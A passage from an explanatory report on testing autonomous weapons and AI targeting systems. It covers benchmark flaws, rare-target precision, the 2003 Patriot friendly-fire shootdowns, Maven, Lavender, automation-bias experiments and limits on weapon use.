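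Maven's worse performance in the Philippines is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the objects there were different too. To separate the two causes, testers can change the background while keeping the object the same. For example, they could drive a lorry from sand to grass and record the network's score for "tank" in both places. If the score changes a great deal while the angle and light stay the same, the network is relying on the ground.

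### Test pictures that are too familiar

Developers commonly shuffle all their images together and set some aside for testing. If the images come from video, one frame may end up in the training set and the next, almost identical frame in the test set. The network then does well on the second frame because it was trained on nearly the same image.

Suppose 80% of the test images have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the network classifies 99% of those correctly but only 75% of the rest. Its benchmark accuracy is about 94%. On the first day in a new valley, no image has a near-duplicate in the training set, so the buyer should expect 75% accuracy at best.

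The usual MSTAR test has a milder form of this fault. The radar looks down at the vehicles at 17 degrees in the training images and 15 degrees in the test images, often at the same individual vehicles on the same ground. Networks score about 99% on it. To test changed conditions, researchers use MSTAR's images of a few vehicles from steeper angles. Good methods typically lose a few percentage points at 30 degrees, and most of them lose far more at 45 degrees. The size of the loss depends on the method and on which vehicles the researchers include, but the 99% score is plainly weak evidence of how well a weapon that dives steeply would recognize its target.

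A test set also becomes less informative each time developers use it to choose between systems. In 2021 and 2022 the Maven team reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. In a hypothetical example, if 1,500 equally good algorithms were each right 70% of the time, made unrelated errors and took the same test of 200 images, the luckiest would score about 80%. Real algorithms share many errors, so the effect would be smaller, but testers should still retest the winner on images not used to choose it.

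### Wrong labels

Testers score a system by comparing its answers with labels people have attached to the images, and labelling is dull, repetitive work. The Maven team first asked volunteers from the armed services to do it, but according to Manson, their labels were inconsistent, and some volunteers got so fed up they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then hired a series of companies, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, and Manson says problems remain.

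Wrong labels can push a benchmark score in either direction. If labellers mistake a certain fuel lorry for a rocket launcher in both the training and the test images, a network that makes the same mistake is marked correct. Random mistakes tend to make a good system look worse, and the effect can be very large when targets are rare. If 100 of 10,000 test objects are targets and labellers wrongly mark 1% of the rest as targets, the test set contains 99 false targets alongside the 100 real ones. A perfect detector would then seem to miss about half of the labelled targets, even though 99% of the labels are correct.

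On a test range, testers know what each target is because they parked the vehicles themselves. For combat footage, someone may have to inspect the wreckage to confirm what the target was. In many stored data sets, the label is only the opinion of the person who looked at the picture.

### An enemy who hides and deceives

An enemy will work hard to defeat a classifier, whereas conditions such as snow interfere with it only by chance. The enemy can camouflage targets to look like their surroundings and set out worthless decoys that look like targets. It may also try to feed misleading data to the people who train the system.

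Deception makes average scores especially unreliable. As the previous section showed, a drone can fail in one of 240 combinations of conditions and still do well on average. An enemy who discovers that combination can place every vehicle in those conditions. Testing under natural conditions, however well sampled, therefore can't establish a minimum level of performance against an opponent who learns.

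Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told reporters in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged", according to an article published by Air Force Times. He expects it to do better in large offensives, when vehicles have to move in the open. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. Matviyuk gave no count of missions, so his figure is an estimate rather than a measurement, but he sells such drones and has little reason to understate what they can do.

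Camouflage can lead to more false engagements, even though missing a camouflaged tank isn't one itself. If drones keep returning without finding anything, a commander may lower the score threshold for an attack, and the drones will then also accept more tractors and buses as targets. Decoys also complicate test scoring. A strike on a dummy tank may harm nobody, but a tester who records "tank correctly recognised" would be counting a successful deception as a correct identification.

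### When targets are rare

Even if the images themselves don't change, precision falls as targets become rarer, as it did in the earlier example of fighters in a town. The table shows this in four invented settings for a detector that correctly classifies 95% of targets and 95% of non-targets.

| Setting | Targets present | Other objects present | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
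| Balanced test set | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| Farmland | 100 | 9,900 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Farmland, with camouflage that cuts detection to 45% | 100 | 9,900 | 45 | 495 | 8% |
| Area of sea that most civilian ships have left | 80 | 20 | 76 | 1 | 99% |

In the farmland without camouflage, five out of six flagged objects are not targets. The detector's accuracy is still 95%, the same as on the balanced test set, because it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

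To bring precision in the farmland back to 95%, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.05%. By the method in the previous section, testers would need almost 6,000 trials without a false alarm to support a rate that low.

Maven's record shows the same pattern. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of the detections were wrong in Somalia, where the team first used its algorithms. Yet during one raid there, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. A detector can be very good at finding people and still raise so many false alarms that most of its detections are wrong.

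*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten wrong detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. If each square kilometre had also held one real target, and Maven had found it, 9% of its detections would have been correct. Analysts can tolerate this error rate because they review the detections and dismiss the wrong ones. A drone that searched 20 square kilometres on its own and treated every detection as a target could attack any of about 200 wrong objects.

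The last row of the table helps to explain why American planners are more willing to use autonomous weapons at sea. In the machine-made transcript of a podcast by Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson relays an argument she heard from people in the field. In a war with China, civilian ships would have had time to leave a given area of sea, and the algorithms would be good enough to detect that something was there, even if they couldn't tell which ship it was. The absence of civilian ships raises precision without any improvement in the classifier. But civilians then depend on the commander being right that they have left, because software that cannot tell one vessel from another would give little protection to a fishing boat that stayed.

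### From images to engagements

Many benchmarks count mistakes per image, although a weapon makes them per engagement. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) tested how people and software search together for armed individuals. It counts a false alarm whenever an observer marks an unarmed person as a target, and totals the false alarms per image. One false alarm in an image of 50 unarmed people would be a rate of 2%, but in an image of two it would be 50%. Readers therefore can't apply a per-image figure to a new place unless they know how many bystanders were in the test images.

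A flying weapon also classifies the same object many times. Suppose it has a 5% chance of mistaking a bus for a target in each of 30 successive frames, and attacks after the first mistake. The chance that it attacks the bus is 79% if the mistakes are independent and 5% if every frame gives the same answer. Real figures lie somewhere in between.

Designers can require several frames to agree before the weapon attacks. This removes most random mistakes, but it doesn't prevent an attack on a bus that looks like a launcher in every frame. Whatever rule the designers choose, testers can't work out the rate of false engagements from the per-image score alone. They have to run the complete weapon with its actual attack rule and count each encounter once.

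### Comparisons with people

In 2024, Bloomberg published figures comparing Maven with human analysts. Air Force Times and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* both relay that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The comparison would be more useful if it included the analysts' rate in bad weather, since people also see less in those conditions. It would also need the number of false alarms on each side, because two analysts who each find 84% of the tanks can differ greatly in how often they mistake other objects for tanks.

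On other tasks, machines do better than people. In *Overhead MNIST* (2021), a neural network scored 96.4% at recognising objects in tiny satellite pictures, while people scored about 85%. The paper notes that people get tired and that not everyone has practised this kind of work. The format also favours the machine, because a thumbnail removes the roads, tracks and buildings that an analyst would normally use to interpret an object.

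The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) questions whether "human accuracy" is a meaningful quantity. It describes a careful study of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which overturned earlier claims about how people compared with machines. On images from 590 classes of objects, the best human labeller made errors less than 1% of the time, fewer than any of the models. How well people do depends on who they are, how much they have practised and what they are allowed to look at. According to Manson, the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline to compare them with.

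Software that makes more errors overall might still be fast enough to notice a civilian whom a person would miss. An analyst once needed 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view just before an American drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second. This is a single case, and the test used recorded footage.

### What newer figures show

Simpson's trial and the Bloomberg figures are old by the standards of machine learning, and recognition software has improved a good deal since. But the public evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists largely of statements by manufacturers and reporters, and includes few test reports that give the number of trials and failures.

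Manson reports that the American military's Maven team began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships. In the summer of 2025, officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She told The Wire China that, despite an enormous amount of data, accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". On a drone boat with a single camera, even a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. She told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones meant to use it. This was partly because of late deliveries, disputes with suppliers and the work of adapting software to many kinds of drone, so poor recognition wasn't the only problem.

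Ukraine has much more experience with automatic terminal guidance. An operator picks a target on the screen and locks the drone onto it, and software steers the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. In 2025 the think tank CSIS published a widely quoted estimate that automatic guidance raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The estimate isn't based on a controlled trial, and success varies with the pilot, the drone and the amount of jamming. An improvement is still plausible, because the guidance removes the most common reason for a miss.

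We can learn very little from hit rates of this kind about how often drones attack the wrong targets. If a unit launches 100 drones and 75 hit the vehicles their operators locked onto, the hit rate is 75%, even if five of those vehicles belonged to civilians. Better guidance would make drones more likely to hit targets chosen by mistake. A low hit rate also doesn't mean that many civilians were hurt, because a drone that loses its signal may crash in a field.

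A few guidance errors do involve wrong targets, for instance when the lock jumps from a tank to a car beside it. Unless a second drone is filming, the unit may record that as an ordinary miss, or even as a hit. Because a person chose the original target, the figures don't measure how well the same drone would choose targets itself. Matviyuk's "less than half" comes closer to measuring that, but it counts targets the software failed to find, not civilian vehicles it might have attacked.

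### Tests that narrow the gap

The simplest improvement, at almost no expense, is to keep every image from one place, season or sensor out of the training set and test on those, instead of splitting all the images at random. Testers then repeat this with a different place left out each time, and report the worst result as well as the average. If a system scores 95% on new images from familiar places and 70% on a place it has never seen, the 25-point difference is an estimate of how much it depends on familiarity. This method removes most near-duplicates of training images from the test set and exposes networks that have learned the background. It can't cover a region nobody has pictures of, and it doesn't correct wrong labels.

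Testers can also collect examples of objects that resemble the target. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes an excavator detector whose false detections were often ground graders, another construction machine. After its developers retrained the classifier with graders as a separate class, precision rose from 81% to 91% and accuracy from 89% to 95%. For a drone that searches for rocket launchers, the equivalents might be cranes, logging lorries and irrigation equipment. But retraining helps only with lookalikes that somebody has noticed, and each new region has its own machinery that could be mistaken for the target.

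An armed force can test a weapon against deception by setting up an opposing team that tries to make it fail. The team should choose its own camouflage, decoys and timing, without guidance from the developer. It needs several attempts, because a real enemy would watch what the weapon does and adapt. A useful report would state how many attempts the team made and how soon it first succeeded. If the team finds no weakness, that doesn't show that the error rate is low, because its attempts are not a random sample and it can try only the tricks its own side has thought of.

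Trials in ordinary units reveal problems that no stored data set contains, such as tired operators, slow networks and confusing screens. Special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's first algorithms because they found them useless. The 18th Airborne Corps has since tested more systematically, running at least ten rounds of experiments in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Although the series began in late 2020, more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Maven's algorithms still failed in the Ukrainian snow. An exercise can include only the ground, weather and equipment available to the army that holds it.

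Each of these tests covers only some conditions, so the wording of the result matters. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, argue that a claim about robustness has to name the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the standard for passing. Evidence of robustness to one kind of change, such as fog, doesn't establish robustness to another, such as camouflage. They also warn that results can go out of date after a system enters use, as the data, the model or its surroundings change. They drew up 43 requirements for robustness audits from earlier research and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. In 81% of the ratings, the practitioners agreed or strongly agreed with the requirement. No one has yet tested the requirements in real audits.

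How much an auditor can check also depends on access. An auditor who can only submit images and read the answers cannot tell whether the test images were near-duplicates of the training images. To check that, the auditor needs the training data, or at least a list of the places, dates and sensors they came from.

Maven remained usable during its weeks of poor performance in Ukraine because analysts discarded its wrong detections while the suppliers retrained the algorithms. An army whose autonomous weapon had the same problem would have to stop using it until new images arrived for retraining. Otherwise, attacks on the wrong targets might be the first sign that anything had changed.

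## What have past strikes shown about machine errors and human checks?

Maven's analysts could discard its wrong detections before they led to an attack. Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system could also overrule their computer during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, yet Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. These are the best-documented mistaken attacks by a highly automated weapon, because several official bodies investigated them and published at least some of their findings.

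A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its computer tracks objects in the sky and classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, a human is "in the loop", meaning the battery fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, the human is "on the loop", and the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

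### How a Patriot crew mistook a Tornado for a missile

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard instantly. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Before they fired, their equipment queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, a device that answers coded signals from its own side, and received no reply.

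The computer had classified the object by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the missing IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A reply from the transponder would have prevented the attack. The board concluded that the device had a fault the aircrew didn't know about, most likely a power failure. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, the battery could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of nearby air traffic.

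The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules of engagement. An audit that checked only whether the crew obeyed those rules would therefore have found nothing wrong. The inquiry board listed the rules among the causes because they were too weak to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led the Army's study of the human errors in both shootdowns, puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two accounts may count from different moments. The British board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew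 could have waited for that if it had a minute, but had little chance of doing so in less than ten seconds.

### How an order to get ready destroyed an F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so that the computer could not fire until somebody switched a launcher to "ready". *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters, who only wanted the batteries to prepare, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor looked for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

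The weapon couldn't fire until a person acted, and the officer's order met that requirement, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that it would work as an approval. A reviewer who read only the procedure might have counted the standby rule as human control over each attack.

US Central Command's investigation gave a different account of the human error, finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. In both accounts, staff at several posts accepted the same false information, so their agreement added little protection, just as a second classifier adds little if it fails on the same inputs as the first.

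### What the tests had found, and what nobody tested

The Army had reason to expect the misclassifications. UPI (2003) described a 1988 exercise in which jamming blocked both radio and IFF signals. When friendly fighters strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired" on them 50% of the time. With IFF working, the figure fell to 6%. UPI took these numbers from a master's thesis by a retired Marine officer, so its account is second-hand. A 1993 test again produced what the National Research Council called unacceptably high levels of simulated friendly fire.

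UPI also reported a simulation, presented in 1995, in which waiting 60 seconds before firing cut the likelihood of shooting down a friendly aircraft by 86% and let no additional hostile aircraft through. Friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, while every hostile aircraft stayed off those paths for at least 90. Waiting works only if the crew believes it is looking at an aircraft. The computer had labelled the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery, which made waiting seem dangerous, even though a delay could have given the crew time to correct the error.

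Operational tests of Patriot had revealed the same classification problem. According to Hawley, developers kept looking for technical solutions and assumed that operators would make up for the remaining errors, but nobody tested that assumption. Army testers treated soldiers' performance as a secondary matter that questionnaires could mostly cover. When operators did badly in tests, officials usually called it a training issue to fix later, and most of these issues never received attention.

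The training made operators even less likely to catch the computer's mistakes. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft. The British inquiry found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

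### One error in 20,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But Patriot also shot down two coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same 30 days, so the loss rate was about one per 20,000 flights, which would look very good in a test. However, American Patriot units made only 11 engagements, so 18% of their engagements were false.

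Both figures are correct. As with the rare targets in the previous section, even a tiny error rate produced a large share of wrong attacks because there were few real missiles. The error rate per encounter was lower still, since several batteries could observe the same aircraft. By the earlier formula, testers would need about 60,000 trials without an error to support a rate of one in 20,000. The board also noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. The batteries were running a largely automatic procedure designed for heavy missile attacks while many friendly aircraft were flying.

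### What more human control achieved

The Defense Science Board called for operators to be more involved in the battery's decisions, with new software, displays and training to support them. It also wanted the armed forces to repair the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in many exercises, and to improve how air-defence units share information. An operator who sees only the computer's label and a missing IFF reply has little basis for rejecting the label, even with full authority to do so.

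After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force tightened control by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the restriction put Patriot out of action. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how many people on the ground would have died because of it.

The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes this as a step back from full automation, but says the Army still hadn't reorganised its training to develop real expertise. In a test of improved software after the war, friendly fire and the conditions that cause it were still far too frequent. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests, particularly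 when events departed from the script.

Hawley gives no counts for these tests, so readers can't calculate whether the error rate fell. He also had a stake in the argument, because he had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble. But the Defense Science Board agreed with him about control and training. His main conclusion is that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He doubts that even well-trained people can reliably supervise a complex automated system, because they have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and then intervene within seconds.

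### Did anyone approve the attacks in Libya and Ukraine?

The British investigators who examined the Tornado's loss had its data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both armed forces. Outsiders have had no comparable material on two drones that commentators often cite as evidence that autonomous weapons have already hunted people.

The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported the drone's use there in a final report to the Security Council, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). According to Just Security's account, the Libyan government's side used the drone to find supply convoys and retreating enemy forces, and to attack them without a data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. STM disputes this and says a human operator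 is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes from start to finish.

The missing data connection doesn't establish whether a person approved the target. An operator could have locked the drone onto a lorry before the link ended, or the drone could have searched the road and picked the lorry itself. Both attacks would look the same to someone on the ground. Wreckage could identify the model, but would not normally show who had chosen the target. As with the Altius, the manufacturer's description doesn't show how a particular unit used the drone, and STM has a commercial interest in the answer.

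The claims about Russia's V2U loitering munition come from Ukrainian military intelligence, which says Russia began using it in February 2025. According to Just Security, the drone can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without operator control, even where jamming blocks radio signals. Ukrainian intelligence also published details of the drone's components, including a commercial Nvidia computing module of a kind that can run image-recognition software.

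The hardware makes the claim plausible, but the same module could steer the drone by comparing the ground with stored pictures, or follow a target that a person had chosen. Ukraine has better access to fallen V2Us than anyone else outside Russia, and also has reasons to publicise Russian use of autonomous weapons. To establish how one attack happened, investigators would need the drone's software and settings, and a record of any operator commands.

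### What approval reportedly meant in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system, so a person had to approve its proposals before an attack. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation of it by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

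The officers said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred identifications and found about 90% of them correct. It then let staff adopt the system's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake, because these armed wings had no women.

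If the reported 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. Checking that each target was a man would have removed only the women. A civilian man who had the same name as a fighter, or a fighter's old phone, would still have passed. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people on such a list are there by mistake, and that 30 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 30 women, but 70 of the remaining 970 people, or about 7%, are still listed by mistake.

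The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said the system was a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

The six officers' accounts are detailed but anonymous, and outsiders cannot compare them with Lavender's output or the army's approval records. The army's denial doesn't fully rebut them, because a database that combines sources can still produce a ranked list, and a rule requiring verification doesn't show how long analysts spent on it or how many names they rejected. The army could answer much of the criticism by publishing those two figures. If the officers are right, a human formally approved every target, but the software in effect decided who was a militant.

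### The school in Minab

In the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg's June article, which NDTV republished, says the Pentagon had announced an investigation. The article reports no findings from it and doesn't say that AI had any part in choosing the target.

Bloomberg reports that the US military used Anthropic's AI tools in its operations against Iran, but that isn't evidence that software proposed the school as a target or that an operator relied on software when approving the strike. An outdated map, a wrong coordinate, a missile that missed the base or a misread image could each have led to the school being hit. Each error would need a different remedy, and AI might have played a role in some but not others.

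Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help prevent targeting mistakes. Software might, for example, compare a target with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This could help if the military's records were out of date, but it would not prevent a missile from going astray. Until investigators publish what went wrong, the Minab strike cannot count as evidence against either AI targeting or human approval.

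### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is excessive reliance on an automated system. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, or to follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence.

In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 1999, students carried out simulated flight tasks, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the events they had to respond to, while those with it noticed only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to mention them. They also followed the aid's wrong advice about 65% of the time, although other instruments on the screen showed that it was wrong.

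In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task, identifying aircraft. Some received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

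This suggests that very short training courses could be risky, because operators might learn enough to trust a system without learning when to doubt it. But the researchers did not randomly assign people's level of AI knowledge, so another difference between the groups could explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public at a screen, with no weapon and no approaching enemy. Soldiers might be more careful because lives are at stake, or less careful because they are tired and under pressure.

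Recent public research on soldiers provides little evidence about whether they catch wrong targets. Wood and colleagues cite a large literature on bias in decision-support systems, including a 2026 study by Paul Lushenko of how AI affects strategic decisions in the US military. Strategic decisions usually allow far more time than a Patriot crew has, so results about them may not apply to approving single targets. A more useful experiment would mix known false targets with real ones, give soldiers the screen and the time they would have in combat, and count how many of each kind they rejected.

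### What should an autonomous weapon be compared with?

People also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. A fair comparison of attacks with and without human approval therefore has to count the errors people actually make, including those they add to the machine's output.

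The table shows how much this matters, using invented figures for software that proposes 1,000 targets, 900 of them right and 100 wrong.

| Who decides | Right targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked | Wrong share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon attacks everything the software proposes | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Hurried reviewers reject 1% of right and 5% of wrong targets | 891 | 95 | 9.6% |
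| Careful reviewers reject 5% of right and 80% of wrong targets | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |

An army that already relies on hurried reviewers could truthfully report that removing them would barely change the error rate, but this wouldn't show that the weapon is good enough, because about one attack in ten hits a wrong target either way. As in the earlier example of approval over video, careful review is preferable where it is feasible, even though here it lets 45 real targets escape. The number of attacks also matters. If hurried reviewers can process only 100 proposals a day and the weapon alone can attack 500 targets a day, attacks on wrong targets would rise from about ten a day to 50.

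The hurried reviewers in the table approve almost 99% of the proposals, but careful reviewers would too if the software were nearly always right. Testers can tell hurried review from careful review only by measuring how often reviewers reject targets known to be wrong.

The right comparison also depends on the time available. A person has almost no time to examine a ballistic missile that will arrive in seconds, so a battery's automatic mode should be compared with the slower defence a crew could provide, including the missiles the crew would fail to stop. A drone searching a town for fighters can often circle for several minutes while an operator studies the video, so evidence that operators elsewhere approved targets in 20 seconds would be a poor reason to let that drone attack without approval.

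## Can limits on use and checks inside the weapon replace approval of each target?

Limits on use and checks inside the weapon can largely replace approval where civilians are rare and targets are distinctive, as on the open sea where the anti-radar munition searches for warships. People set the limits before activation. The checks operate afterwards and block an attack if a condition fails, for example because the drone has left its permitted area. These measures are a much weaker substitute in a town, where a tractor in the permitted area at the permitted time can pass every check if the classifier identifies it as a rocket launcher with high confidence.

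Armed forces already depend heavily on limits on use. According to the ICRC, they use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time, so their record is weak evidence about a mobile weapon that searches a populated area.

### What each limit removes from the test programme

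Limits on use reduce the number of conditions that testers have to cover. In the earlier example, the drone that hunts launchers could meet 240 combinations of terrain, weather, camera angle and vehicle. If commanders may use it only over farmland and in two of the four kinds of weather, 24 combinations remain. To support an error rate below 1% in each combination, testers need 7,176 trials without an error. At 20 trials a day, those take about a year, while trials for all 240 combinations would take almost ten years.

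| Limit | What testers can leave out | What the commander has to know | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type: rocket launchers only | Other military targets, but not civilian lookalikes | Which launchers the enemy has, and which local machines resemble them | The enemy moves its rockets onto ordinary lorries |
| Area: one valley | Terrain and buildings found only elsewhere | Who lives, works and travels there, and where friendly troops are | Refugees or friendly troops enter |
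| Duration: two hours | Light and weather that the forecast rules out | Traffic at that time of day, and the age of the latest survey | The launch slips into the evening rush |
| Number: three attacks | Nothing, though it caps the harm | How many launchers are in the valley | The launchers leave and the drone goes on searching |

Area and duration also determine how many non-targets the drone encounters. Suppose it watches a road that carries 40 civilian vehicles an hour, and its false alarm rate is 0.1% for each vehicle. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false engagement is about 4% in one hour and 21% in six. The limit on attacks doesn't change the drone's accuracy, but a drone that may attack three times can make at most three false engagements, however bad its classifier is and whoever is in the valley.

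The commander has to understand the weapon as well as the valley. The ICRC compares this with precision-guided bombs, whose users need to know that a smoke screen can defeat laser guidance. The commander might need to know that the drone's false alarms double at dusk, which a report with only an average error rate would not show.

A limit also cannot reliably constrain a weapon that can change it. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would have states ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.

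### How limits lose value after activation

Suppose a survey finds no civilians in a valley, and civilian vehicles enter it at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that none has entered is about 90% after one hour, 55% after six and 9% after a day. Real traffic doesn't keep to a steady average. If someone shells the next village, families could fill the road in minutes, and a two-hour limit that looked cautious at take-off would be far too long.

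The ICRC expects such changes to be more likely in larger areas, over longer periods and in fast-moving situations. It also holds that instructions issued before an attack are not a sufficient precaution, because attackers must still do everything feasible to cancel an attack that has become unlawful. A commander who has set careful limits therefore still has to keep watching the area if feasible, and needs a way to act on what observers see.

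Landmines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons, are an older example of relying on limits. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them, and a 1996 protocol on landmines called for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long the mines stay active. Most states decided that such measures did not protect civilians well enough from anti-personnel mines, and agreed to ban them in 1997. This history is more worrying for a weapon that waits among civilians for weeks than for a munition that disarms itself after two hours at sea.

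### Should autonomous weapons attack only military equipment?

The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, partly because the status of these objects rarely changes before a strike. They are also easier to recognise. For instance, a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature and shape of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. The ICRC adds that the limit matches how armed forces use most autonomous weapons today, and that it would be most effective if states agreed to it before anyone developed weapons for other kinds of target.

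A limit on target types restricts only what the weapon is meant to attack. A drone restricted to missile launchers can still mistake a crane for one, and a launcher it identifies correctly may be next to a clinic. The ICRC therefore combines this limit with others, including a rule against using the weapon where civilians are present.

Some states oppose new restrictions in general. In September 2026 Turkey told the UN experts that references to control should not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It also wanted autonomous functions to remain permitted within mission parameters that a human had already authorised, and did not accept that the text created standards beyond existing law. Turkey did not mention the ICRC's limit in that statement, but its position is hard to reconcile with such a limit,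 because existing law allows attacks on lorries and buildings that the enemy is using. The ICRC itself describes its proposed restrictions as additional to existing law. In November, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the push for binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters.

There is also a practical objection to the ICRC's limit, because many armies fight enemies who move troops and rockets in ordinary pickups and lorries. An army could still attack these vehicles under the limit, but a person would have to approve each one. An enemy that knew this could use civilian vehicles and jam the radio links that approval depends on. The objection is more serious if jamming often makes approval impossible rather than just slower. But most lorries in a war zone are likely to be civilian, so an autonomous weapon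 would probably make the most mistakes when attacking this kind of target.

### What a mathematical proof can cover

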